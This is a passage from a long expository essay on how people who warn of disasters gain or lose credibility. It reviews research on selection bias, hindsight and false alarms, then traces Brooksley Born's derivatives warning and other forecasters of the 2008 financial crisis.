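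Selection bias is much worse for disasters than for economic surveys. Denrell and Fang had a list of about 50 economists and could see all their forecasts, but after a disaster nobody has a comparable list of people who gave warnings. The finding therefore applies well to a television pundit who comments on everything and has now been right about a crash, but poorly to an insider who warned about one system and can show the evidence. Outsiders should ask the pundit for their other predictions and the insider for the test results.

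### Why people reward the hit anyway

People seem to have trouble discounting extreme success even when they can see how luck produced it. In *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012), Denrell and Chengwei Liu studied games of many rounds in which one success could make the next more likely, so early luck could compound. In these games, the players with the very highest scores were on average less skilled than the players just below them.

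Skill alone rarely produces an extremely high score. A player who has a 60% chance of winning each round, regardless of earlier results, will win 45 or more of 50 rounds in fewer than one in 300,000 games. Someone with 45 wins has therefore almost certainly been helped by luck that made later wins more likely after early ones, which can help mediocre players too. People whom Denrell and Liu asked to judge players from their results still tended to take the most successful as the most skilled.

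The same could happen with people who give warnings. One correct call brings interviews, which lead to tips and introductions, so the forecaster starts the next forecast from a better position than anyone else. Doing badly despite these advantages is a worse sign than doing badly without them. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) considers when a one-hit wonder should be ranked as less able than someone who failed twice, an order few people would think of.

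The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that forecasters who were right have a strong incentive to mention it, while nobody usually gains from publishing a list of someone else's false predictions. He said his mother, who calls herself a psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year and had been right twice in the previous 15. She talked a lot about those two years, and Levitt had to remind her of the other 13.

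Trusting a forecaster who called a rare event is partly reasonable. A listener who has heard of only one prediction can judge only by that one, and correctly predicting something rare is better evidence of skill than correctly predicting something ordinary. The mistake is not asking how many other predictions there were. Keohane calls this base-rate neglect, meaning that people attend to the vivid recent success and ignore how often the forecaster, or similar forecasters, have been wrong.

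### Famous experts and accurate ones

Starting in 1988, with a second round in 1992, Tetlock collected the kind of predictions that are usually lost by asking nearly 300 experts about the political future of dozens of countries. About two thirds had doctorates, and some were well known, but they took part on condition that he kept their names secret. Each question offered a few possible outcomes, such as a governing party losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election, and the experts said how confident they were in each. He collected about 80,000 predictions.

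According to Collins's summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat someone who gives each of three outcomes a 33% chance. They did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted no change. Nearly all were overconfident, some massively. Style of thinking distinguished the better experts from the worse, but years of experience did not. Tetlock told Freakonomics that the mark of a poor predictor was dogmatism, by which he meant being slow to change one's mind and listing only the reasons in favour of one's own prediction.

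The experts most sought after by the media made bolder and less accurate predictions than other experts. This supports the sceptical view in Tetlock's column that competition for airtime does not weed out poor forecasters. It is only a correlation, however. Producers may prefer guests who sound certain, or guests may become more certain after years of being asked their opinion. Either way, people who trust experts because they are often on television are trusting forecasters who are, on average, slightly less accurate.

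The experts in Tetlock's study answered questions he had set about general politics, and he did not pick out people who had warned of a particular catastrophe. But he also found that readers took the word "could" to mean anything from a 1% to a 60% chance. Someone who says that a disaster could happen can claim credit if it does, without having said anything false otherwise. A listener who took "could" to mean 60% will remember the warning as bold and specific, whatever the speaker meant.

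### Sounding competent by mentioning danger

A warner may gain some credibility before anything has happened. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, gave Americans recruited online two descriptions of the same thing, each by a different person. The topics were a trek in the Amazon, installing a computer program and a recipe for wildebeest stew. The two descriptions differed mainly in one sentence. For example, one guide to the trek mentioned leeches that can cause serious burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. The participants then said which writer seemed more competent.

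Of the 111 people who took long enough to have read the texts, 73% chose the writer who mentioned leeches and 22% the one who mentioned birds. The split was 69% to 26% for the computer program and 56% to 41% for the recipe. Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a one-in-three chance because participants could also answer "don't know". Hardly anyone did, so an even split between the two writers is a stricter standard. By that standard, only the recipe result could easily be chance.

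To test whether people just pay more attention to bad news of any kind, Boyer and Parren replaced the neutral sentences with negative ones that described no danger, such as a statement that the Amazon is Brazil's poorest region. About 60% to 73% of participants still preferred the writer who mentioned the danger. The preference disappeared for a seaside resort and a brand of nappies, where an earlier group of readers had seen little difference in danger between the two versions.

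In another of their studies, the effect appeared only when people had already read a description that left out the danger. The 69 participants read the descriptions one after the other and rated how useful each was from 1 to 7. Among descriptions that people read first, the one that mentioned the danger scored 5.4 and the one that didn't scored 5.5. If this holds outside the laboratory, a warner gains most when the audience can compare the warning with an official statement that everything is fine, which is often how journalists present it.

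Warners clearly gained only in how competent they seemed. When Boyer and Parren also asked 68 people about honesty and pleasantness, the overall result for honesty was no better than chance, and people found the writer who mentioned danger less pleasant. This would fit the idea that warners gain respect but not jobs, since people choose colleagues partly because they like them.

Warnings about leeches are very different from warnings of a financial crisis. Knowing about leeches is also more useful to a traveller than knowing about birds, so participants may have been rewarding practical advice. None of them learned whether the warnings were true. Boyer and Parren speculate that this is common in everyday life too, because people who hear of a danger tend to avoid it instead of testing it. A source of false warnings could therefore keep a good reputation for a long time, which might plausibly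 explain how a constant pessimist keeps an audience between disasters.

### When the disaster seems obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias works against people who ignored a warning. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave participants evidence about the risk of flooding at a riverside property. Some had to decide in advance whether a city should pay an operator to watch its drawbridge through the winter as a precaution. Only 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the cost. Others read parallel evidence as jurors after a flood had occurred, and 57% found the city negligent for not hiring the operator.

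Most people deciding before the flood made a choice that most jurors condemned after it. The jurors also gave a higher estimate of the flood's likelihood. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a version of the task designed to counteract this hindsight bias, but it made no significant difference.

In his interview, Denrell gives the milder example of people who said early on that Elvis Presley or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. That was probably a sensible reading of the evidence, but others later dug up their remarks to make them look foolish. Officials who dismissed a warning may have been just as sensible. If so, the warner's reputation rises partly because the officials' reputation has fallen further than it should.

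But the same bias can also reduce the credit a warner gets, because a disaster that seems obvious in hindsight seems easy to have predicted. In the earlier example, the specific warning raised the chance that the warner had insight from 10% to 62.5%, because only 1% of people without insight would have given it. If a listener forgets after the crash how unusual the warning was, and comes to believe that 10% of people without insight would have given it, the chance rises only to about 14%.

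*On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally* (2015), by David Danz and colleagues, links hindsight bias to decisions about whom to rely on. The researchers asked people online to predict events at the 2010 football World Cup and, once the results were in, to recall their predictions. They measured hindsight bias by how far the recalled predictions had shifted towards the actual results. The same people also played a game in which they chose whether to delegate a decision to somebody else, and hindsight bias led to worse choices. This may be because a person who wrongly remembers having foreseen a result has less reason to value anybody else's foresight.

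Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is judging. People who had no opinion before a disaster, or who were already critical of those in charge, can blame officials freely and have no reason to belittle the warner. Colleagues in the same field are more likely to feel that they knew it too, or that everyone did. If so, a warner would do better with the public and opposition politicians than with the profession that ignored the warning. Neither experiment tested this, because neither included a warner. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants judged a city, and those in the World Cup study made choices in a game.

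A dated document should help the warner against both forms of the bias. It shows that at least one person saw the danger, and the dismissive replies that often survive with it show that others did not find the danger obvious.

### What a failed prediction costs

If people lost no credibility for false alarms, little would stop them from issuing warnings at random. The evidence suggests that they do lose some, but sometimes only a little. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants received a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, which gave some groups more false alarms than others.

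People followed advice to salt the roads less when it had produced many false alarms, and they made worse decisions as a result. The effect was modest, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not noticeably help. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. This makes sense, because a night without freezing is unsurprising after a 30% forecast but makes flat advice to salt the roads look like a mistake.

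The effect may be larger outside the laboratory. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study shows that people stop heeding a weather service that often errs, even though it continues to issue warnings.

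Individual forecasters and campaigners can avoid even that much accountability by choosing distant dates. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them had passed without the catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck worry that this record damages trust in more careful climate science, but they did not measure trust, so their data cannot show how much damage there has been. The failed predictions often came from people who do not do climate research, but the public may well blame climate researchers for them, which would be unfair.

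For a long time psychologists had reason to think that a failed prediction might even strengthen a prophet. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger and two fellow psychologists joined the group under false pretences. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the flood did not come, a new message explained that the group's goodness had averted it, and believers who had shunned publicity set out to win converts. The book became a founding text of the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and try to relieve it.

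Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to show that this account is largely false. Martin's followers sought converts well before the predicted date. One of them, the physician Charles Laughead, sent out two press releases and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. The psychologists also interfered with the group they were observing by fabricating psychic messages. Henry Riecken, for instance, pretended to have spiritual authority, and he later conceded that he had set off the events at the story's climax.

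Later studies of other groups had already failed to find what Festinger described. A Pentecostal group that expected an apocalypse did not start seeking converts when the apocalypse failed to come. A Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, found that failed predictions harmed their recruitment.

Many scholars of religion nevertheless hold that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Kelly disputes this too, arguing that researchers find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones. The same selection problem affects successful warners, but in the opposite direction. One influential review listed five groups as survivors, but on Kelly's reading two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what became of another.

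A religion that offers its members a whole way of life can survive a failed prediction and even flourish, as the Jehovah's Witnesses have. Martin's followers had less to fall back on because their group had formed around a single prediction.

Martin named a day and an unmistakable event, so she could not be partly right. Her followers could see on the morning of December 21 that she had been wrong, and some had given up a great deal because they believed her. By contrast, an economist who expects "a difficult year" predicts nothing so definite, and few listeners have staked their jobs on the forecast. How much a failed prediction hurts a forecaster seems to depend on whether anyone can tell that it failed and whether the people who trusted it suffered for doing so. Forecasters who want to keep an audience therefore have a reason to be vague, which is unfortunate, because only specific predictions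 can show a forecaster's insight.

### Between the laboratory and a public career

None of this research follows an individual forecaster through a real disaster. Boyer and Parren's participants judged strangers' competence for a few minutes and had nothing at stake. People who readily choose a name on a screen might never consider giving that person a regulator's job. Denrell and Fang's economists kept filling in the same survey whether their forecasts were right or wrong. Simmons and Sutter studied real disasters, but the warnings came from a government service that people cannot replace with a rival after a bad year.

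The experimental designs also leave out organizations. In nearly all of them, one person judges another without an employer or party to protect. In practice, the people who decide whether to appoint a warner to an office or an inquiry have usually known the warner for years, and some of them made the decisions that the warning criticized. To measure how a correct warning affects someone's standing in that setting, researchers would have to record the standing of warners and of people who dismissed the danger before an event, then track both groups for years. They would also need to include warners whose disasters never came. Without such a study, the best available evidence comes from the careers of people who warned of particular disasters. These cases are fewer and messier than experimental data, but they involve real jobs and power.

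## Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

Brooksley Born's case is unusually well documented. She and the officials who opposed her testified to Congress in 1998, so the dates of their positions are on record, and several of those officials returned to power just as the crisis struck. Her later career can therefore be compared with the careers of those who dismissed her warning.

### What Born's agency asked

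A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, while others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, are private deals between two parties. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, gave the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable rate and fears that rates will rise. It can sell futures contracts on an exchange, which will earn it a profit if rates rise. Or it can agree a swap with a bank, in which it pays the bank a fixed rate and receives a variable one that covers the interest on its loan. Either way, the company ends up with a fixed cost. On the exchange, a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if one of them defaults, but with the swap, the company bears the risk that the bank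 will default.

The same contracts let a speculator bet enormous sums on interest rates while putting up very little money.

In 1996, Born became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the small federal agency that oversees futures markets. She had been a partner in a leading Washington law firm since 1974, had run its derivatives practice, and had been on President Clinton's shortlist for attorney general. But she had much less standing with the politicians who oversaw the agency. In *Commodity Clash*, Hagstrom (1997) describes her looking grim at a Senate hearing while senior senators from both parties cheerfully announced a plan to loosen regulation of the exchanges.

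In 1993, before Born arrived, the CFTC had exempted individually tailored swaps between large institutions from most of its rules. It could still punish fraud, but nobody had to keep records or report to it. By mid-1997 the main types of OTC contract had a notional value (the sum on which payments are calculated) of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. The contracts themselves were worth perhaps 3% of that, or $860 billion. There had already been some huge losses. Orange County in California had gone bankrupt after speculating with public money, and Procter & Gamble had sued its derivatives dealer for fraud.

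In May 1998 the CFTC published a "concept release", a request for comments that may or may not lead to new rules. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998), contains 75 numbered questions, including whether dealers should keep records, report their positions or hold a minimum amount of capital, and whether swaps should go through a clearinghouse. The commissioners wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind", that they might loosen the rules as well as tighten them, and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. One of the four commissioners, Barbara Holum, dissented because she thought some of the questions did not suit an over-the-counter market.

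### Why the other regulators objected

The other financial regulators had tried to stop the release. Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, a 2009 profile, gives Born's account of a meeting at the Treasury on April 21. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, told her the CFTC had no legal authority over these contracts. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that merely asking about them would drive business abroad. Within hours of the release, the two men and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint statement. In the statement, released by the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998), they expressed "grave concerns" and said they were prepared to seek legislation.

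Their legal argument was better than it looks in hindsight. Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, explained in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony* that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were legally futures. But the law did not allow the agency to exempt futures on certain securities from having to trade on an exchange. If swaps were futures, existing swaps on those securities might therefore be illegal, and anyone losing money on one could try to get out of paying. By asking how it should regulate swaps, the CFTC implied that it thought they were futures.

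Born replied that the release did not change the legal status of any contract. She pointed out that the regulators' own working group had acknowledged the agency's authority over swaps in a 1994 letter to Congress. Her staff had looked for signs of market disruption and found none. Summers offered only anecdotes about business moving abroad, with no figures, so Born's argument seems to have been stronger on this point. In late July she nevertheless promised not to propose new rules on swaps until Congress returned the following year.

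In *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, Greenspan (1998) went further and argued that there was nothing to regulate. He said that commodity law existed mainly to stop people from cornering a market, which is possible with wheat but not with dollars, and that professional traders could check for themselves whether their partners were solvent. Yet he also had "no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom at the next significant downturn". He and Born both expected heavy losses but disagreed about whether those losses would endanger anyone besides the traders.

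Poor personal relations also worked against Born. Rubin later described her approach as strident, and her friends suspected sexism, which Greenspan denied. In FRONTLINE's *Brooksley Born*, an interview from August 2009, she recalled that her former aide Michael Greenberger answered complaints that she wasn't a team player by saying nobody had ever given her a uniform. Levitt has said that things might have gone differently if she had got to know the others.

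### What Born predicted

In July 1998 Born told a House committee that derivatives losses could reach ordinary Americans through pension funds, insurers and local governments. She also warned that if Congress passed the law her opponents wanted, nobody could respond to an emergency in much of the market.

Two months later Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, almost collapsed. It reportedly had less than $1 billion of capital left and derivatives covering $1.25 trillion. No regulator had known about its OTC positions, and its lenders had apparently not known how much it owed others. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the lenders together, and they put in about $3.6 billion. Born gave her strongest warning in testimony on October 1 (CFTC, 1998). She said that unlimited borrowing in the OTC derivatives market "may pose grave dangers to our economy" and compared it with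 the borrowing that had contributed to the Great Depression.

In that testimony, Born did not mention house prices, mortgages or credit default swaps, the contracts that insure against a borrower's default and that nearly destroyed the insurer AIG in 2008. She gave no date or probability. In her FRONTLINE interview, she said she had not foreseen such a pervasive collapse, partly because the market was still much smaller in 1998 and partly because she did not realize until LTCM how far one firm's failure could spread. Journalists later described the warning as more specific than it was. FRONTLINE's *Profiles in Courage* (2009), for example, cites credit default swaps as an instance of what she had warned about in 1998.

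She did identify how one default could bring down other firms, because firms could borrow almost without limit and nobody could see who owed what to whom. That is a good description of why AIG's troubles were so dangerous. It is much more specific than predicting "trouble in the markets", though less specific than naming a type of loan and a year.

Born was not the only person to warn about derivatives. Charles Bowsher, who ran the government's audit office, told Congress in 1994 that the sudden failure of a large derivatives dealer could threaten the whole financial system, and the investor Warren Buffett called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in a letter to shareholders published in 2003. Bowsher's warning was earlier than Born's and at least as clear, but hardly anyone remembers it. Because his agency audits and advises, nobody needed to pass a law to stop him, and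 journalists had no dramatic fight to retell.

### Vindication without effect

Born's warning was first tested within months, but she gained nothing from it. When she testified about LTCM, committee chairman Jim Leach invited her to claim vindication. She refused, and later told FRONTLINE that it had seemed wrong to take credit for something so potentially disastrous. That same week, members of Congress had attached a ban on new CFTC rules for swaps through March 1999 to a farm spending bill, and the ban soon became law.

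LTCM had not settled the argument, because both sides could cite it as evidence. The bank regulators could say that the lenders had solved the problem with their own money. William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed, told the U.S. House of Representatives that a sudden collapse would probably have cost the lenders $3 billion to $5 billion, which he thought they could have managed in normal markets. At the same hearing, Greenspan said that if banks had lent foolishly, their shareholders should be the ones to complain. According to the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees asked for a study of OTC derivatives because of both the LTCM affair and the CFTC's concept release, which suggests that they saw Born as part of what had gone wrong in 1998.

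White House aides asked Born about a second term. She declined because she could no longer do anything effective about derivatives, and left in June 1999. The regulators' working group, which now included her successor, unanimously recommended that most of the market stay outside the commodity law. Summers supported the resulting bill in June 2000 (*Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony*). That December, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed nearly all the CFTC's power over OTC derivatives. It also restricted the SEC and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to these contracts.

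Born repeated her warning in 2003, after the energy company Enron collapsed. According to an excerpt in Stanford Law School's *Brooksley Born to Receive John F. Kennedy Profile in Courage Award*, she said similar disasters were "waiting to happen" until Congress changed the law. By June 2008 the market had grown to more than $680 trillion.

### Born after 2008

Born gained most in honours. In May 2009 Caroline Kennedy presented her with the Profile in Courage Award. According to JFK Library's *Federal Officials who Championed Fiscal Responsibility Honored* (2009), Sheila Bair was the only other winner honoured for warnings about the economy. Bair had warned about predatory lending and was by then running the agency that insures bank deposits. Born had already been honoured for her legal career. Her official biography, FCIC's *Brooksley Born*, lists a lifetime achievement award from 2005 and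 a place among Washington's greatest lawyers in 2008. The crisis added recognition for the episode in which she had lost.

Newspapers profiled Brooksley Born as a modern Cassandra, and in October 2009 FRONTLINE broadcast a documentary about her, *The Warning*. Alan Greenspan, who had opposed her, told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his view of markets, and Arthur Levitt, another old opponent, said that regulators should have considered the implications of the growing derivatives market.

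The only office Born gained was a seat on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, to which the Democratic leaders of Congress appointed her in 2009. In April 2010, she asked Greenspan in person whether the Federal Reserve had failed to carry out its mandate. The commission's majority concluded that the 2000 act had been a key turning point in the lead-up to the crisis, while the four Republican appointees dissented. The report came out in January 2011 (Haggerty 2022, *Lessons Learned*), six months after Congress had passed its reform. Born later joined the Systemic Risk Council, which could only make recommendations. Stanford Law School's *Oral History of Brooksley E. Born* describes it as an independent group working for financial reform.

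Public vindication did not bring Born a post in the Obama administration, but the evidence that she was excluded is weak. She was 68 when the administration took office and had been retired for years. She had always intended to return to legal practice after the CFTC, and there is no sign that she wanted another government job. She was planning a trip to Antarctica while the new economic team settled in.

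### Who wrote and enforced the new rules

Judged by the policies later adopted, Born's record looks excellent at first. In August 2009 she told FRONTLINE that as many derivatives as possible should trade on regulated exchanges and go through clearinghouses, with strong federal regulation of the rest. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 did most of this. Dumas (2025) explains in *The CFTC's Role in Financial Stability from Deregulation to Reform* that the act gave the CFTC authority over the large swap dealers, which must now hold money against losses and follow rules of conduct. Many swaps must trade on open platforms and pass through clearinghouses, and dealers must report their trades to regulators.

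Other people wrote the law, and they had strong reasons of their own. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, who had run the New York Fed during the crisis, sent Congress an outline in May 2009, five days before Born's award ceremony. It already included clearing, reporting and capital requirements. Committees under Barney Frank and Collin Peterson in the House, and Christopher Dodd and Blanche Lincoln in the Senate, then worked on the text. In September the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standardized OTC derivatives should trade on exchanges or electronic platforms and go through clearinghouses. The European Union passed a similar law in 2012, and its legislators were not acting out of respect for Born. All these policymakers had seen the US government commit about $180 billion to AIG, which probably explains the core of the reform almost by itself.

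A former opponent, Gary Gensler, enforced the rules. As a senior Treasury official under Summers, he told Congress in 1999 that swaps should stay outside the commodity law, though he added that this did not necessarily mean leaving them unregulated (*Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance Gary Gensler*). When President Obama chose him to run the CFTC, Senator Bernie Sanders held up the nomination for months because of Gensler's part in the 2000 act. Gensler told senators that he and his colleagues should have done more to protect the public. He became an aggressive regulator. In August 2009 he publicly complained that the Treasury's draft bill contained too many exemptions, and under him the CFTC wrote dozens of new rules.

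Born's reputation may have mattered most here. The story of 1998 made it embarrassing for her former opponents to appear lenient on derivatives, and it gave critics like Sanders something specific to hold against them. That would fit the idea that a warner is useful for assigning blame. But Gensler may simply have changed his mind after seeing the crisis, or wanted more power for his own agency, as agency heads usually do. Gensler (2010) said in July of that year that he knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in nearly 30 years. This was true, but it also spread the blame to other countries.

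Summers became director of the National Economic Council, the president's main economic policy staff, in January 2009. Four years later he was a leading candidate to chair the Federal Reserve, but withdrew when several Democratic senators made clear they would oppose him, partly because of his record on deregulation. He and Gensler both held office despite having been wrong in 1998, but Gensler had to apologize publicly, and Summers's error may have contributed to his losing the job he wanted most. Geithner, whose Treasury job in the 1990s had been in international affairs, suffered less from the dispute.

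This case therefore largely supports the sceptical view that office goes to insiders whatever they predicted. The insiders had experience of running agencies and the trust of a new president. But they returned with a different policy, and by 2009 they shared many of the concerns Born had wanted to raise.

It is unclear whether Born's proposals would have prevented the crisis. AIG had sold insurance on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay claims, and it could hardly have sold so much if it had had to post collateral from the start. But in 1998 the CFTC had only asked whether such rules were needed, and many of the banks' worst losses came from mortgages themselves and from relying on short-term loans. Born told Stanford Magazine that the unregulated market had made the crisis deeper and more widespread, which seems right. That August she went further and told FRONTLINE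 that the crisis had happened because nobody oversaw the market, which is harder to defend. Clearinghouses also concentrate risk in one place, as her agency noted in 1998.

Congress has slightly weakened the 2010 rules. In 2014 it repealed most of a provision, originally Lincoln's, that would have pushed much of the swaps business out of insured banks. The main requirements on clearing, trading and reporting, which govern the market that worried Born, are still law in 2026. Much of the current argument is about products that barely existed in her time. Dumas, who works for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, complains that the CFTC has enforced its powers unevenly. He is most worried about newer products, such as contracts that let people bet on elections and sports, and futures that never expire. He also warned against Brian Quintenz, President Trump's nominee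 to head the agency. The White House later withdrew the nomination, and Michael Selig took over in December 2025.

### Economists who warned

Raghuram Rajan was already an insider, as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), when he gave a paper at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. The conference was meant to celebrate Greenspan's career. Rajan argued that bankers and fund managers earned bonuses in good years but did not pay for the losses in rare disasters, so they had reason to take risks that rarely led to losses. He also warned that if banks began to doubt each other's solvency, lending between them could freeze and cause a full-blown crisis. This happened in 2007 and 2008, although Rajan had not named a date. Summers, who was in the audience, called the paper's basic premise largely misguided.

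Rajan became chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry in 2012 and governor of India's central bank in 2013. No one else in this group gained such a powerful post. His famous paper may well have helped, but the Indian government had already asked him in 2007 to lead a committee on financial reform, before the worst of the crisis. As with Churchill, nobody can tell how much of his rise was due to his having been right.

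William White was the chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. At Jackson Hole in 2003, he and his colleague Claudio Borio argued that central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain a boom in credit and asset prices, even when inflation was low. White retired in 2008 and then chaired a review committee at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, until 2018. Most central banks never accepted his advice on interest rates. But the international bank rules of 2010 included a capital requirement that regulators can raise when credit grows unusually fast, and the indicator they use came from research by Borio and others at the BIS. This is one of the clearest cases in which people who gave a warning also had a usable proposal ready. The BIS got its idea adopted, though White is still little known outside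 central banking.

Nouriel Roubini of New York University became the most famous of the group. In September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust would probably push the United States into a deep recession, and he described how mortgage defaults could spread through the financial system. The forecast was specific and largely correct. But in early 2005 he and Brad Setser had warned of a different crisis, perhaps as soon as that year or the next, in which foreigners would stop financing American deficits and the dollar would fall sharply. Instead, investors rushed to buy dollars in 2008. In 2012 Roubini said that a "perfect storm" could hit the world economy in 2013, but none did. He remained in demand as a speaker and commentator but did not return to government, where he had worked under Clinton. People who correctly predict rare events are often poor forecasters in general,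 so a listener would want to see all his predictions before relying on him for the next crisis.

Robert Shiller of Yale added a chapter on housing to the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, showing that American house prices had risen far beyond anything in a century of data. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 2013, mainly for research on asset prices begun decades earlier. He shared it with Eugene Fama, who had told the *New Yorker* in 2010 that he didn't even know what a bubble meant. The prize committee was rewarding research methods and did not have to decide which of them had been right about 2008. The prize also went to Ben Bernanke, in 2022, for work on banks and the Great Depression. As chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2007, he had said that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

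Hyman Minsky died in 1996, so the crisis could add only to his reputation. He had argued that long periods of calm lead lenders and borrowers to take more risks. At first most borrowers can repay their loans out of income. Later, more of them can pay only the interest and have to keep refinancing. Finally, some can't even pay the interest and need the price of what they bought to keep rising. When it stops rising, they all have to sell at once. In 2008 a publisher reissued his main book, and the next year Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, gave a speech called "A Minsky Meltdown". His theory fits the crisis well, and his admirers reasonably credit him with understanding how crises happen. They sometimes also credit him with predicting this one, but he did not predict it, since he gave no dated warning.

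### Bezemer's list

In 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer published a paper naming twelve people who had predicted the financial crisis, in response to the many economists and officials who said after 2008 that nobody had seen it coming. To qualify, someone had to have publicly predicted that a fall in property prices would damage the wider economy, said roughly when, and explained their reasoning. The list includes Shiller, Roubini, Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Steve Keen, Michael Hudson and the investor Peter Schiff, but not Rajan or White.

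Bezemer's rules are good ones, and much stricter than those journalists use. Born would have failed them because she gave no date and did not mention property. Bezemer also noticed that several people on his list relied on models that track debts and money flows between households, firms and banks, which standard models of the time mostly left out. If that is more than a coincidence, their method may be more useful than the list of names.

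Bezemer compiled his list of twelve by looking for correct predictions after the event. He did not count the wrong ones, whether from the same people or from others using similar models. Without that count, twelve may be no more than luck would produce. Some of the twelve had also long been pessimistic. Kurt Richebächer, for example, who died in 2007, had been warning about American credit for decades.

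The others' later forecasts are a rough substitute for the missing count. Schiff predicted that the government's response to the crisis would bring runaway inflation, but American inflation stayed low for the next decade. Keen expected Australian house prices to fall by as much as 40% and made a bet with another economist, Rory Robertson. Prices rose, and in 2010 Keen honoured the bet by walking more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to the country's highest mountain, wearing a T-shirt printed with an admission that he had been hopelessly wrong. He deserves some credit for making a forecast that could be proved wrong. Two failures do not discredit all twelve people on the list, but they suggest that being on it is weak evidence that a person's next forecast will be right.

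### Whether economics changed

If the warners had gained authority within their profession, other economists should have started to work differently. Ernest Aigner and three colleagues tested this in *The Focus of Academic Economics* (2018) by comparing articles published before and after the crisis. They used more than 440,000 articles from 1956 to 2016 and looked more closely at 400 of the most cited papers. Economists wrote more about financial instability after the crisis, but they found no major change in theory or method. Aigner and his colleagues contrast this with the Great Depression, after which economists rebuilt much of the field around the ideas of John Maynard Keynes.

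Article counts are a crude measure of changes in ideas. Many models gained a banking sector after 2008 but kept their old names, and eight years may be too short for a new approach to reach the most cited papers. But the result fits the careers described above. The subject of the warnings became respectable, and economists already at the top of the profession studied it with their existing tools. They also edit the journals and choose whom to hire. They had some reason for caution, because one correct forecast is not much reason to abandon a method, especially when several of the forecasters disagreed with one another.

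### How long the credit lasted for Meredith Whitney

Meredith Whitney was a bank analyst at CIBC World Markets. On October 31, 2007, she wrote that Citigroup, then one of the largest banks in the world, was so short of capital that it might have to cut its dividend. Citigroup's shares fell sharply, its chief executive resigned within days, and it cut the dividend in January 2008. Whitney became one of the best-known analysts on Wall Street and set up her own firm in 2009.

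In December 2010 Meredith Whitney told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities, counties and other local borrowers, amounting to hundreds of billions of dollars. Asked about timing, she said people should start to worry within the next 12 months. The rating agency Moody's had counted only 54 defaults among the local borrowers it rated from 1970 to 2009. Investors were already pulling money out of municipal bond funds, and they pulled out much more in the following weeks.

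The wave of municipal defaults that Whitney predicted never came. Defaults in 2011 totaled a few billion dollars, and municipal bonds returned about 10%, more than American shares. Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, and Puerto Rico defaulted on a very large debt a few years later, but neither was part of a wave like the one she had described. Whitney complained that people had misread her timing, though by then the 12-month period had become the best-known part of her forecast.

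About three years after the Citigroup call, her reputation from it still helped move a market she knew much less well. Banks and cities fail in different ways. A city can raise taxes and cut services for years before it stops paying its lenders, and it has no depositors who could start a run. Viewers were judging her claim about cities by her record on banks, and most of them could check it only by waiting. Because she had given numbers and seemed to have given a date, they could see within about a year that she was wrong. Most pessimistic forecasts on television are harder to check. Some investors still trusted her, and a large investment firm backed the hedge fund she opened in 2013, which lost money and closed within two years.

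## Warnings before the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war

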